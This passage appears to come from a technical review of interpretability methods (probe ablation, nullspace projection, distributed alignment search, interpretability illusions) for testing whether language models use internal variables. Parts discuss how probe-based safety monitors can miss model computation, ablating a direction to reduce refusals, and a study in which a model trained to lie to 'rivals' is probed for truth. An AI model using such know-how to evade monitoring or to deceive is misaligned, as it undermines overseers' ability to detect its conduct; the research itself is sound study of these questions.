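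Jiang concludes that single-direction ablation cannot test whether a model needs a variable. That seems right, but a claim about a probe direction is narrower. If the later layers use the first entry, a failure after ablation shows that the behaviour depends on that entry, even if a copy exists elsewhere. The new probe can learn to use the second entry, but the later layers can't, because their weights are fixed. A large drop is therefore evidence that the behaviour depends on w. A near-zero drop is evidence only against w, so a researcher has to remove the other copies as well before saying that the model doesn't use the variable at all.

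Ablating the mean difference does better on the refit check than ablating the probe weights. In the example, the mean difference points along (1, 1), and ablating it turns (y, y) into (0, 0). In general, ablating it makes the average activations of the two classes equal. The covariance c in the probe formula w = Σ⁻¹c is then zero, so a new least-squares probe has zero weights and predicts the same value for every input, as does a new logistic regression probe. This holds exactly only for a yes-or-no variable and on the examples used to compute the means, so the refit check is still worth running on new examples.

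Copies of the variable also affect how to interpret comparisons between layers. In Pythia-410M, the probe was most accurate at layer 22, but ablation did the most damage at layer 9, where it caused an average drop of 21 points, with a standard deviation of 23 across four training runs. The two layers were also far apart in the smaller models described earlier. The peak at layer 9 shows where the model was most sensitive to losing one direction, but the behaviour may have depended more on the variable at another layer, where other copies made up for the loss.

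### Removing every direction a probe can find

A test that tries to remove all the copies is older than this debate. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing a property from a model's activations and measuring how its behaviour changes. They used iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Project its directions out of the activations.
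3. Train a new probe on what is left, and project out its directions too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Delete all the collected directions together while the model runs.

For h = (y, y), this takes two rounds if each probe uses a single entry.

Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from the 768-dimensional final activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Before removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly when it could see them in the input.

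| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing grammatical relations had by far the largest effect, but this is weak evidence that the model uses them, because deleting any 738 of its 768 dimensions ruins the model. The evidence for part of speech is much stronger, because removing random directions instead lowered the model's accuracy by only about 4 points. A probe for the start of a phrase was 85% accurate, against 59% for guessing, but removing that property didn't lower the model's accuracy at all. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no clear relation to the damage from removal.

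The result for phrases covers only the final layer. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words in BERT's input and removed phrase-boundary information from the middle layers, accuracy fell slightly, so the model may use phrase boundaries before the final layer. The averages also don't show how much the effect varies between types of word. With the words masked, removing part of speech reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%.

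They also checked whether the edit had removed more than the property by giving the model the correct labels back and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had destroyed other information too.

Jiang applied this method to small models trained on parity, brackets and S₃, a task in which the model tracks the order of three items through a series of rearrangements. The measure is the relative drop,

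(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance).

The relative drop is the fall in accuracy divided by the original margin above chance. If accuracy falls from 99% to 60% and chance is 50%, the relative drop is 39/49, or 80%. In Jiang's tests on parity and S₃, ablating a single direction gave relative drops of 0 to 4.9%. Removing the whole set of directions gave drops of 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of the same size gave drops of at most 4%. The contrast between removing one direction and removing the whole set may be less sharp than these results suggest, since ablating one direction in another of Jiang's parity tests gave drops of 19% in Mamba and 32% in a transformer.

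In eight of the ten combinations, the removal was at the last of four layers, which is followed only by a normalisation and the output head. The output head is normally linear, and a linear head cannot use information that no linear probe can find, so a complete erasure at this layer was almost certain to ruin the answers. The large drops do show that the near-zero results from single directions were misleading, but they give little evidence about what the earlier layers use.

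The bracket results are more informative because the removal took place earlier. Deleting 32 directions lowered performance by 0.83 in the transformer and 0.56 in Mamba, while deleting random directions lowered it by less than 0.04. The evidence is weaker for two older recurrent architectures, LSTM and GRU, where deleting 32 random directions lowered performance by 0.28 and 0.14. Larger removals are hard to interpret because every bracket model reached the limit of 100 directions, which is most of a 128-dimensional layer, and deleting that many random directions lowered performance by between 0.31 and 0.64.

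### Erasure that stops short

The refit objection also applies to some of these larger removals. After 100 directions were removed from the LSTM trained on parity, a new probe was still 86% accurate, but the model had lost 97% of its above-chance accuracy. The model failed even though the variable was still present, because it depended on the deleted directions and could not use the information that was left.

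One Mamba model showed the opposite pattern. Removing 23 directions brought a new probe down to 51.4%, close to chance, but the model's accuracy didn't fall. This is odd at the last layer, because the output head must still have received the answer. Perhaps a component survived that was too small for the probe to use, given its penalty on large weights, and the final normalisation enlarged it. The average drop for Mamba on parity was 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.40 across four training runs, so any single run is weak evidence.

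Complete erasure is harder in wider models. In pretrained versions of Pythia and Mamba with 768 dimensions, fine-tuned on parity, removing up to 256 directions lowered performance by 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. But across parity and brackets, the probe's accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. The drops again varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

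Even if every linear probe fails, the variable may survive in a non-linear form. Suppose a reading is 0 whenever y is "no", and either −1 or +1 with equal probability whenever y is "yes". The average is 0 in both classes, so a linear probe finds nothing, but squaring the reading recovers y exactly. An MLP in a later layer could do something similar. Training a non-linear probe on the erased activations is a useful check, but its failure does not prove erasure. Jiang cites earlier work in which an edit that blocked one non-linear probe did not block another.

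### Completeness and selectivity

Removing more directions is more likely to eliminate the target variable, but also more likely to eliminate other variables. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure completeness, which is how fully an edit changes the target variable, and selectivity, which is how little it changes other variables. They define reliability as the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit that does nothing scores zero despite being perfectly selective.

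In their test, BERT chooses between "lock" and "locks" in sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The target variable is whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural. Whether the nearby noun, "keys", is singular or plural is the variable that should stay the same. They train a separate "validation probe" for each variable on examples where the two are independent, so that neither probe can rely on the other variable.

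After an erasing edit, the validation probe should be undecided. If it gives "plural" a probability of p, completeness is

1 − 2|p − 0.5|.

A probe that still assigns 90% probability to one value therefore gives a completeness of 0.2. A counterfactual edit is instead meant to change singular to plural, and its completeness is p. The table shows results for the final layer, with the strength of each edit chosen to maximise its reliability.

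| Edit | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | Erasing, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erasing, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Counterfactual, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Counterfactual, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same linear classifiers as nullspace projection, but moves the activation across their boundaries instead of deleting the directions. The large gap between the two methods' results must therefore come from the type of edit. But no method was reliable at every layer, and the non-linear edits did better than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9.

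Canby and colleagues suggest that erasing edits score badly because no sentence corresponds to them. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives an ordinary sentence, but English has no noun without a grammatical number. An erased activation is therefore unlike anything the validation probe was trained on.

A low completeness score may therefore come partly from a flaw in the measurement. Suppose an edit makes every activation identical, and the validation probe happens to give that one activation a 99% probability of "plural". Completeness is then 0.02, even though the activations no longer carry any information about grammatical number and a refitted probe would perform at chance.

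A refitted probe shows whether the information is still there. A validation probe shows whether something trained on ordinary activations, as the model's own later layers were, would still register a definite value. Earlier critics of erasure asked whether a model could be fine-tuned to use the remaining information. Canby and colleagues make the related point that explaining an existing model requires knowing whether it already uses that information.

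### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can recover a variable that an edit fully erased at one site, for instance by using attention to copy it from other token positions. Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and trained new probes on the layers above. With the words visible, these probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual after removal from any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points less accurate after removal from higher layers. The refit check is therefore worth repeating at several later layers, since passing it at the edited layer doesn't guarantee that the rest of the model lacked the variable.

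A behaviour can also survive because other components make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many models, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

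They attributed perhaps 30% of it to the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Projection ablation has this side effect too, because removing a component shortens the vector. If an activation has length 10 and a reading of 6 along w, its length after ablation is 8. If a normalisation comes next, it makes everything else in the vector 25% larger than it would have been without the ablation.

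Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair too noisy to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one, at least in the task they studied, in which four chat models judged statements true or false. They first found one or two "core" neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then changed the core's signal by different doses and measured how much other neurons and directions contributed to the correct answer. These contributions closely followed a straight line,

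E(λ) = own + γλ.

For example, a neuron with own = 0.25 and γ = −0.75 contributes −0.5 in the unedited model, where λ = 1, so it works against the correct answer. When an ablation brings the core to λ = 0, the neuron's contribution rises to +0.25. If the core's own contribution falls by 2, the total therefore falls by only 1.25. The neuron is responding to the core in the same way as before, even though it looks as if a backup has switched on.

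A true backup would stay at its normal level until the core's signal was weak enough, then rise. To test for this, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict those at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the range of the response. Of the 81 neurons and directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the core. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. These results are strong evidence against a sudden switch in this task, but the task has a one-word answer, and the researchers chose the components for their links to words about truth and falsity. Compensation may work differently in longer answers.

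On either account, the drop after ablation is a net effect. It correctly measures how much the behaviour changes without w, but it can understate how much w was contributing. Reducing the signal by several different amounts helps, because it shows how the behaviour responds to small reductions as well as to complete removal.

### A null result in hierarchical reasoning models

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) applies the single-direction test to a model that solves puzzles without writing out its reasoning. The model has 27 million parameters and updates two internal states, a slow "high-level" one and a fast "low-level" one, over 16 steps. Linear probes on the final high-level state predicted with 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku digit clashed with another in its row, and with 96% accuracy whether the model's maze solution contained a valid path.

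Ablating the probe directions had little effect on either puzzle, and no more than ablating random directions did. Setting the whole high-level state to zero at every step reduced the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points, so the state itself did matter. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the probe directions have no special causal role.

This is a fair conclusion about the directions, but the comparison with random directions can't show that the model doesn't use clashes or paths. Those variables may have remained readable after the edit. Repeated training runs give some reason to think so. When Rodrigues and Kang trained the same Sudoku probe several times, the resulting directions had a typical cosine similarity of 0.71, so ablating one would leave another with √(1 − 0.71²), or about 70%, of its length. For some maze variables, such as whether a cell was near the start,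 the directions from different runs were almost perpendicular, so ablating one would barely affect another.

The Sudoku probes also have a selectivity problem. The directions for clashes in a row, a column and a box had cosine similarities of about 0.95 with one another. Ablating one removes most of the other two, so even a large drop could not have shown which kind of clash the model was using.

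The model can recover from an edit during its repeated updates. Setting the low-level state to zero at any one of the tested steps lowered the Sudoku score by at most 1 point, but doing so at every step lowered it by 19.3 points. An ablation at a single step could therefore miss a variable that the model recomputes at the next step.

Rodrigues and Kang also tried removing features found by a sparse autoencoder. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. They take this as evidence that the computation is spread across the state. If so, there may be many usable copies of each variable, which is when ablating one direction is least informative. A better test would erase each variable with nullspace projection at every step, check with new probes that it stays unreadable, and compare the drop in accuracy with that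 from erasing random subspaces of the same size.

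## Swapping the direction's value between inputs

Projection ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a direction, but the high-level model usually predicts little more than that the behaviour should weaken. An interchange intervention is a stricter test because the high-level model predicts a specific output for every swap. Causal abstraction is defined by this comparison between the predicted output and the network's. The swapped-in value is also one that the network computes on a real input, unlike the values produced by most steering pushes or the zero in an ablation.

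A swap can still give the predicted output for the wrong reason, especially if the researcher has searched for a direction that produces it.

### Designing the swaps

Suppose a model correctly answers that there are 99 days between 15 March and 22 June. A probe can read the first date from the model's activations, and the researcher's high-level model subtracts the first date from the second. To test whether the model does the same, the researcher runs the question again, but replaces the component that the probe reads with its value from a source question about 20 April and 1 July, which are 72 days apart. The new answer depends on what information that component contains.

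| What the component carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The first date | 63 |
| Only the month of the first date | 68 |
| The second date | 108 |
| The finished answer | 72 |
| Nothing the model uses | 99 |

This source question is useful because all five predictions differ. If the source dates were 15 April and 22 June, the predicted answer would be 68 whether the direction carried the first date, only its month, or the finished answer. The researcher could not determine which of the three the direction carries, even from a perfect score on such pairs.

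The full procedure is:

1. Write down the high-level model, including its rule for the output, and its most plausible rivals.
2. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly without an edit.
3. Choose pairs of base and source inputs on which the rivals disagree.
4. Run the source and record its reading w·s. Then run the base with its reading set to this value, and record the output. (Date probes often have two directions, for the sine and cosine of the position in the year, and the swap then replaces both components.)
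5. Compute IIA for the high-level model and for each rival, with separate scores for pairs where the predicted output changes and pairs where it stays the same.
6. Repeat the swaps along random directions, and also with the whole activation.

A swap that changes a model's output from 99 to 63 is much stronger evidence than one that changes it from refusal to compliance, because very few accidental disturbances would produce exactly 63. Tests of yes-or-no behaviours therefore need more input pairs, chosen more carefully.

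The choice of source inputs also determines what the test measures. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a sentence-completion task in which Mary and John visit a shop, John hands an apple to someone, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. If the source sentence replaces a name with a random one, the test only measures whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is easier than producing the right name.

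### How distributed alignment search works

Early interchange experiments swapped the values of whole neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can fail in the small network that rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees. The network outputs "yes" if its two middle units add up to more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The units hold (−0.34, 0.94) for the input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for (1, 1).

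Suppose we want to change the first input from 0 to 1 inside the network. Copying the first unit's value from the second run into the first gives a total of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is still "no", although the high-level model predicts "yes". The reading along the direction (0.94, 0.34) equals the first input. Swapping along this direction instead gives (0.60, 1.28) and changes the output to "yes", so the first test failed only because it used the wrong coordinates.

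Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions when nobody knows them in advance:

1. Choose a high-level model, a site and a number of dimensions k, and start with a random rotation of the activation's coordinates.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both activations.
3. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, then rotate back.
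4. Let the network finish, and compute a loss that is small when it gives a high probability to the output that the high-level model predicts.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the loss, without changing the network's weights.
6. Repeat with many pairs, then measure IIA on new ones.

If k is 1, the result is a single unit vector d, and the edit is the same as a swap along a probe direction.

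Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives two pairs of items and returns true if the items match in both pairs or in neither. DAS found separate subspaces for "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal", with an IIA of 100%. They could not split these subspaces into representations of the individual items, which is good evidence that the network had computed the two comparisons.

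DAS also reached 100% IIA on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, when the sentences differ in one word. The high-level variable was whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". But the subspace could be split into one part for each word, so it held the words themselves, and later layers could work out the relation between them. Perfect IIA therefore didn't show that the network had computed the relation by that point. A researcher can catch this by testing whether smaller parts of the subspace carry simpler variables.

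To compare a fixed probe direction w with a learned direction d, the researcher should use the same site, number of dimensions and test pairs for both, and train d on other pairs. The learned direction will usually score higher because DAS chooses it by the effects of swaps. The gap shows how much better than w a single direction at that site can do. Training DAS separately for each rival high-level model also helps. If DAS does as well for "the finished answer" as for "the first date" on pairs meant to separate them, the search is flexible enough to fit a wrong hypothesis, and a high score is weak evidence for either model.

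### What the benchmarks found

Mueller and colleagues built one part of MIB to compare methods for locating causal variables. Its tasks are the sentences about Mary and John, sums of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A method scores well if intervening on the part of the network it selects has the same effect as intervening on the variable in the high-level model.

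DAS performed best. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the ordinary entries of the activation, though they are meant to be more meaningful units. For the name task, a private test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data, so a method can't succeed just by memorising the public ones.

This shows that training directly on swaps is an effective way to make them succeed. It is weaker evidence that DAS finds the directions the network normally uses, because the benchmark measures nearly the same thing that DAS is trained to optimise. A related puzzle is that on *CausalGym*, the older benchmark of linguistic tasks, DAS scored two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation (the median across tasks), although the whole activation contains every direction that DAS could choose.

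### How a part can have more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain this result with a short calculation. Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let g be the gradient of the output. For a small change, swapping the whole activation changes the output by g·Δ. Swapping along a unit vector d changes it by

(g·d)(d·Δ),

which is the output's sensitivity to movement along d, multiplied by the change in the reading.

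If we swap the value along each of a full set of perpendicular directions separately, the effects add up to g·Δ. Swapping along one direction can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole activation only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign. The table shows three cases in two dimensions, with Δ = (1, 0), so only the first coordinate differs between the inputs.

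| Gradient g | Effect of the whole swap | Effect along the most effective direction | Effect along the perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.21 | −0.21 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the top row, the output depends only on the coordinate that differs between the two inputs. In the middle row, the most effective direction lies halfway between Δ and g. A swap along it also moves the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs, and this increases the effect. In the bottom row, the output depends only on the second coordinate. Replacing one input with the other would not change the output, but a swap along (0.71, 0.71) still moves it in the predicted direction.

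### Dormant pathways

The bottom row is the case that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call an interpretability illusion. The direction that seems to work is a mixture of two others,

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant)/√2.

The reading along the disconnected direction differs between the two inputs, but later parts of the network ignore it. Movement along the dormant direction can change the output, although the reading there is the same for both inputs. Because of the disconnected part, the reading along v differs between the inputs, so swapping it moves the activation along all of v, including the dormant part, and this affects the output. The network doesn't normally use this pathway to carry the variable.

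This can happen without a search. In the two-coordinate network whose output was pure noise, the ordinary least-squares probe also combined an entry that carried z but had no effect on the output with one that affected the output but didn't carry z.

Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in a language model on the task with Mary and John. They used DAS to find a direction in an MLP's hidden layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names. Earlier researchers had concluded that this MLP contributed almost nothing to the same model's performance on the task. MLP hidden layers are especially vulnerable to the illusion because they are often four times as wide as the vector they write to the residual stream, which leaves at least three-quarters of their dimensions disconnected.

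Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream for the same information, and further experiments confirmed that the model uses it. They consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to illusions, and they don't reject DAS in general. The same mathematics helps explain why researchers can sometimes edit a fact by changing weights that don't seem to store it, since such an edit can also work through a dormant pathway.

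Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can cover even intuitive and desirable explanations. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The first objection has some force, because the network can use a direction that contains a disconnected part. Suppose an activation is (z, z) and the output depends only on the second entry. The mean difference points along (1, 1), and half of its squared length comes from the first entry, which is disconnected from the output. But the second entry also carries z, so a swap along it alone has the full effect. The disconnected part is harmless here, so finding one is not enough to call a direction illusory.

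Makelov and colleagues note that the illusion could equally be described as two subspaces in the layer that both carry the variable but whose effects cancel. In the bottom row of the table, these are the two directions with effects of 0.5 and −0.5. The numbers fit both descriptions, but Makelov and colleagues find this second one implausible because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain a pair that cancels perfectly. That seems right, though for most purposes both descriptions lead to the same practical conclusion, that the layer as a whole doesn't pass the variable on.

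### How much of the effect comes from the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how often swapping a learned direction's value has a larger effect than swapping the whole activation. They began with the last layer at the last token, where swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. They tested 14 models of up to 32 billion parameters. In 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, swapping the value of a direction that DAS learned with its usual cross-entropy loss had a larger effect than replacing the input. The median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times that of replacing the input, depending on the model.

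They then changed only the loss, from cross-entropy to one that penalised any difference from the effect of replacing the input. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, so it favours directions with larger effects. With the new loss, DAS started from the same random directions and ended up a median of 3% from the effect of replacing the input. The excess therefore came mostly from the loss rather than the network.

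Testing on new inputs doesn't reliably reveal the problem. On sentences built from new templates for the task with Mary and John, DAS still had a larger effect than replacing the input in all 13 models tested. The excess generalises because the same unused coordinate can respond in the same way to new names and sentences.

For a fixed probe direction, the theory is more encouraging. If the activation always changes along one line when the variable changes, then, for small changes, a swap along the mean difference has the same effect as swapping the whole activation. A least-squares probe with a heavy penalty on its weights points in almost the same direction. The most effective direction instead lies halfway between the mean difference and the gradient. If θ is the angle between them, its effect exceeds that of the whole activation by a factor of

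½(1 + 1/cos θ).

The median angle at the last layer was about 80°, which gives a factor of 3.3. A learned direction can therefore have more than three times the effect of the mean difference without representing the variable better.

At earlier layers, other token positions also influence the output, so swapping the whole activation at one position may not have the same effect as replacing the input. In six small models, DAS still had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect even though swapping the whole activation had no significant effect. Most of these DAS effects were small (the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the input), but some were large enough to mislead.

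In one example, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed a film review from positive to negative. Swapping the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of replacing the review, while swapping only the component along the DAS direction produced 86%. Much of this excess arose because the direction swap made later layers attend more to the verb. When they held the attention patterns at their original values, almost all of the excess at the verb disappeared. Across all sites, holding the patterns fixed removed 58% of the excess, while the whole-activation swaps kept 90% of their effect.

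These results make DAS's lead in benchmarks less impressive, but its directions may still be useful. A direction may carry the right variable even if its effect is exaggerated.

### Edits outside the natural range

An interchange uses two real activations, but combining parts of them can create an activation that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. They distinguish harmless cases, where the unnatural part has no effect on behaviour, from pernicious ones, where it activates hidden pathways. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that when swapping a learned direction has an effect at a site where swapping the whole activation has none, it looks like a pernicious case.

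A researcher can look for unnatural activations by comparing each edited activation's distance from its nearest unedited neighbours with the usual distances between unedited activations. An unusually large distance is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the swap is misleading, because a large movement along a disconnected direction has no effect on the model's behaviour. The check can also miss a misleading swap that leaves the activation looking natural, as in the two-coordinate network.

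### Checks that separate the cases

The most useful check is to swap the whole activation at the same site, on the same input pairs. If the full swap has the predicted effect and the probe direction accounts for most of it, a dormant pathway is an unlikely explanation. If the probe direction has a much larger effect than the whole activation, the network does not normally produce the excess at that site.

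If swapping the whole site does nothing, another token position may hold a copy of the variable, so changing one copy isn't enough. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also swap the site together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, and subtract the effect of swapping that other part alone. They choose the other part on training pairs and measure the effect on test pairs. If swapping the whole site has no effect, either alone or together with the other part, but swapping a single direction within it does, the site is a strong candidate for a dormant pathway.

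A more specific test is possible in the hidden layer of an MLP. The MLP next multiplies the hidden activations by a known matrix, so the researcher can remove the part of w that this matrix sends to zero and swap the value along what is left. If the network uses w, that value should still differ between the inputs, and swapping it should still produce the effect. If the effect came from a dormant pathway, the value is almost the same on both inputs, and swapping it does almost nothing. This test isn't available in the same form for the residual stream, because many later components take it as input, each with its own weights.

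Finally, repeating the swap with attention held fixed shows whether the effect depends on changes in attention. A network may normally use a variable to direct its attention, so this dependence is not suspicious in itself, but it is if swapping the selected direction alone changes attention and swapping the whole activation does not.

### The calendar-date experiment

Fadnavis and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 2B for the number of days between two dates. A linear probe for a date's position in the year reached an R² of up to 0.996, where 1 is perfect, but removing the probe's subspace lowered the model's accuracy on these questions by only 0.6 percentage points. Removing a four-dimensional subspace found by a search method they call DAS lowered it from 42% to 0%.

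The two subspaces were about 88° apart. Random subspaces would be almost as far apart, because a random unit vector in d dimensions has on average only k/d of its squared length inside a given k-dimensional subspace. The expected angle is therefore about

arccos √(k/d).

Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so this angle is 88.3° for k = 2 and 87.6° for k = 4. Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the probe is no closer to the model's computation than a random subspace, and that probe-based safety monitors could miss a change in what the model is doing.

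The search projected a subspace out of the activation and adjusted the subspace according to the probability of the correct answer. It used no source inputs and no swaps, so it was not DAS in the usual sense. The main text says that the search minimised the loss on the correct answer, which would find directions the model doesn't need. But the supplement's list of symbols says that it maximised this loss, and the reported final values of the training objective are between −71 and −119, whereas the loss itself cannot be negative. The search must therefore have looked for the four directions whose removal raised the loss the most.

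Worse performance after removing a subspace doesn't show that the subspace carries the dates. Removing this one raised the loss on the correct answer by about 69 nats (units of loss measured with natural logarithms). A model without either date that guessed evenly among 365 possible durations would have a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9 nats. The edit therefore did far more than hide the dates. After the ablation, none of the model's answers began with a whole number, so its score of 0% reflects a failure to give a number rather than wrong calculations.

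The random controls were also smaller edits, because a random subspace contained only 4% of the activation's length, while the searched subspace of the same dimension contained 19%. The four directions along which the activations varied most are a better comparison, and removing them lowered accuracy by 18.5 points. They were 86.7° from the searched subspace, close to the angle expected by chance, so a subspace at a near-chance angle to the searched one can still affect accuracy. The proposition that links the angle to the effect assumes that activations vary equally in every direction, but Gemma's were concentrated in about 12 dimensions.

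The paper's introduction describes a probe at layer 20, with an R² of 0.996, but the main ablations were at layer 1, where the probe's R² was 0.981. Fadnavis and colleagues also measured the angle between the probe at each of the 26 layers and the subspace they had found at layer 1, and it was close to chance at every layer. This doesn't show what a search at layer 20 would have found.

Several other checks support a narrower version of the result. The damage was fairly specific to date questions. Removing the searched subspace didn't reduce accuracy on 80 addition questions or 80 counting questions, though accuracy on 80 questions about removing items fell from 37.5% to 27.5%. Five searches from different random starts all found four-dimensional subspaces whose removal left accuracy at 2% or less. Removing subspaces found by similar searches reduced accuracy from 44% to 0% and from 51% to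 0% in two Qwen models, and from 51% to 6% in Gemma 2 9B. The angle also stayed close to chance with new training splits, other wordings and non-linear probes.

The subspace transferred only partly to differently worded date questions. Removing it lowered accuracy from 17.5% to 8.5% on one new set of templates, compared with a drop from 36% to zero on the original kind. Some of what the search found was probably specific to the original wording. Consistent with this, the autoencoder features closest to the subspace at layer 1 responded to forms of "to be", such as the "is" at the end of the prompt, rather than to dates.

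The negative result for the probe is also uncertain. The probe's subspace contained only about 3% of the activation's length, less than a random subspace did, so the edit fails Jiang's test for whether a single-direction ablation is large enough to interpret. Two methods for erasing linear information about the date didn't lower accuracy either, which supports the negative result, but without a refit check, a usable copy of the date could have survived. The clearest evidence against reading too much into the probe is that a date probe reached an R² of 0.956 on Pythia 1.4B before the model was trained, when it could not have learned to calculate durations.

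Fadnavis and colleagues moved activations within the searched subspace towards those of a date about 180 days away. They report that this shifted the "mechanism" by 71 days while the probe's error stayed below 6 days. But they measured the shift by matching the edited coordinates to those of other dates, not by having the model generate a new answer. An interchange would test the subspace directly. Suppose the base question is about 15 March and 22 June, and the source question is about 20 April and 1 July. If the subspace carries the first date, swapping in its value from the source should change the answer from 99 days to 63. Fadnavis and colleagues leave training with counterfactual losses to future work.

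## How far a result carries: prompts, positions, layers and checkpoints

A swap, a push or an ablation gives a result for one model, one site and one collection of prompts. In causal inference, transportability is the question of whether a causal effect found in one population holds in another. Joshi and colleagues trace many failed attempts to edit language models to unexamined assumptions about transportability.

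In the simplest case, the populations differ only in their mix of cases, and the effect in the new population is a reweighted average:

new average effect = Σₖ (effect on prompts of kind k) × (share of kind k in the new population).

Suppose ablating a direction lowers refusals by 60 percentage points on direct requests and by 10 on requests framed as fiction. The average drop would be 55 points on a test set with 90% direct requests and 10% fiction, but only 25 points among users who send 30% direct requests and 70% fiction.

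The formula requires the edit to have the same effect on each kind of prompt in both populations. This is a fairly mild requirement for a fixed network, because the same prompt and the same edit always give the same output scores. It fails if the edit has different effects on prompts grouped as one kind, or if the new population contains kinds that nobody tested. Changing the network is a harder problem, because a new checkpoint can respond differently to the same prompt, and reweighting old results won't reveal this. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether theory can predict in advance which prompts an edit will work on, so for now researchers have to test each case.

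### Prompts on which two variables coincide

A probe can measure one thing on the prompts used to fit it and something else on other prompts. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this with a game. The system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each prompt also uses new letters to stand for 0 and 1, so the letter the model writes is unrelated to the bit.

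With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so a truth probe fitted only on ally prompts is the same probe as one fitted to the prescribed answer. With a rival, the two labels are always opposite, so if the probe's AUROC for truth on rival prompts is a, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 1 − a.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Google's Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally prompts had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival prompts, which is almost perfectly backwards. The truth was still linearly readable, because a probe fitted on ally and rival prompts together scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The cosine similarity between the two probes was 0.53, so the second was not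 just the first with its sign reversed, which would have given −1. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and there was no comparison with equal numbers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

Fitting a new probe for every prompt can also make a change in the probe look like a change in the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Probes refitted for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival prompts, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, so most of the apparent change in the model came from refitting the probe. On one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both classified held-out ally prompts perfectly.

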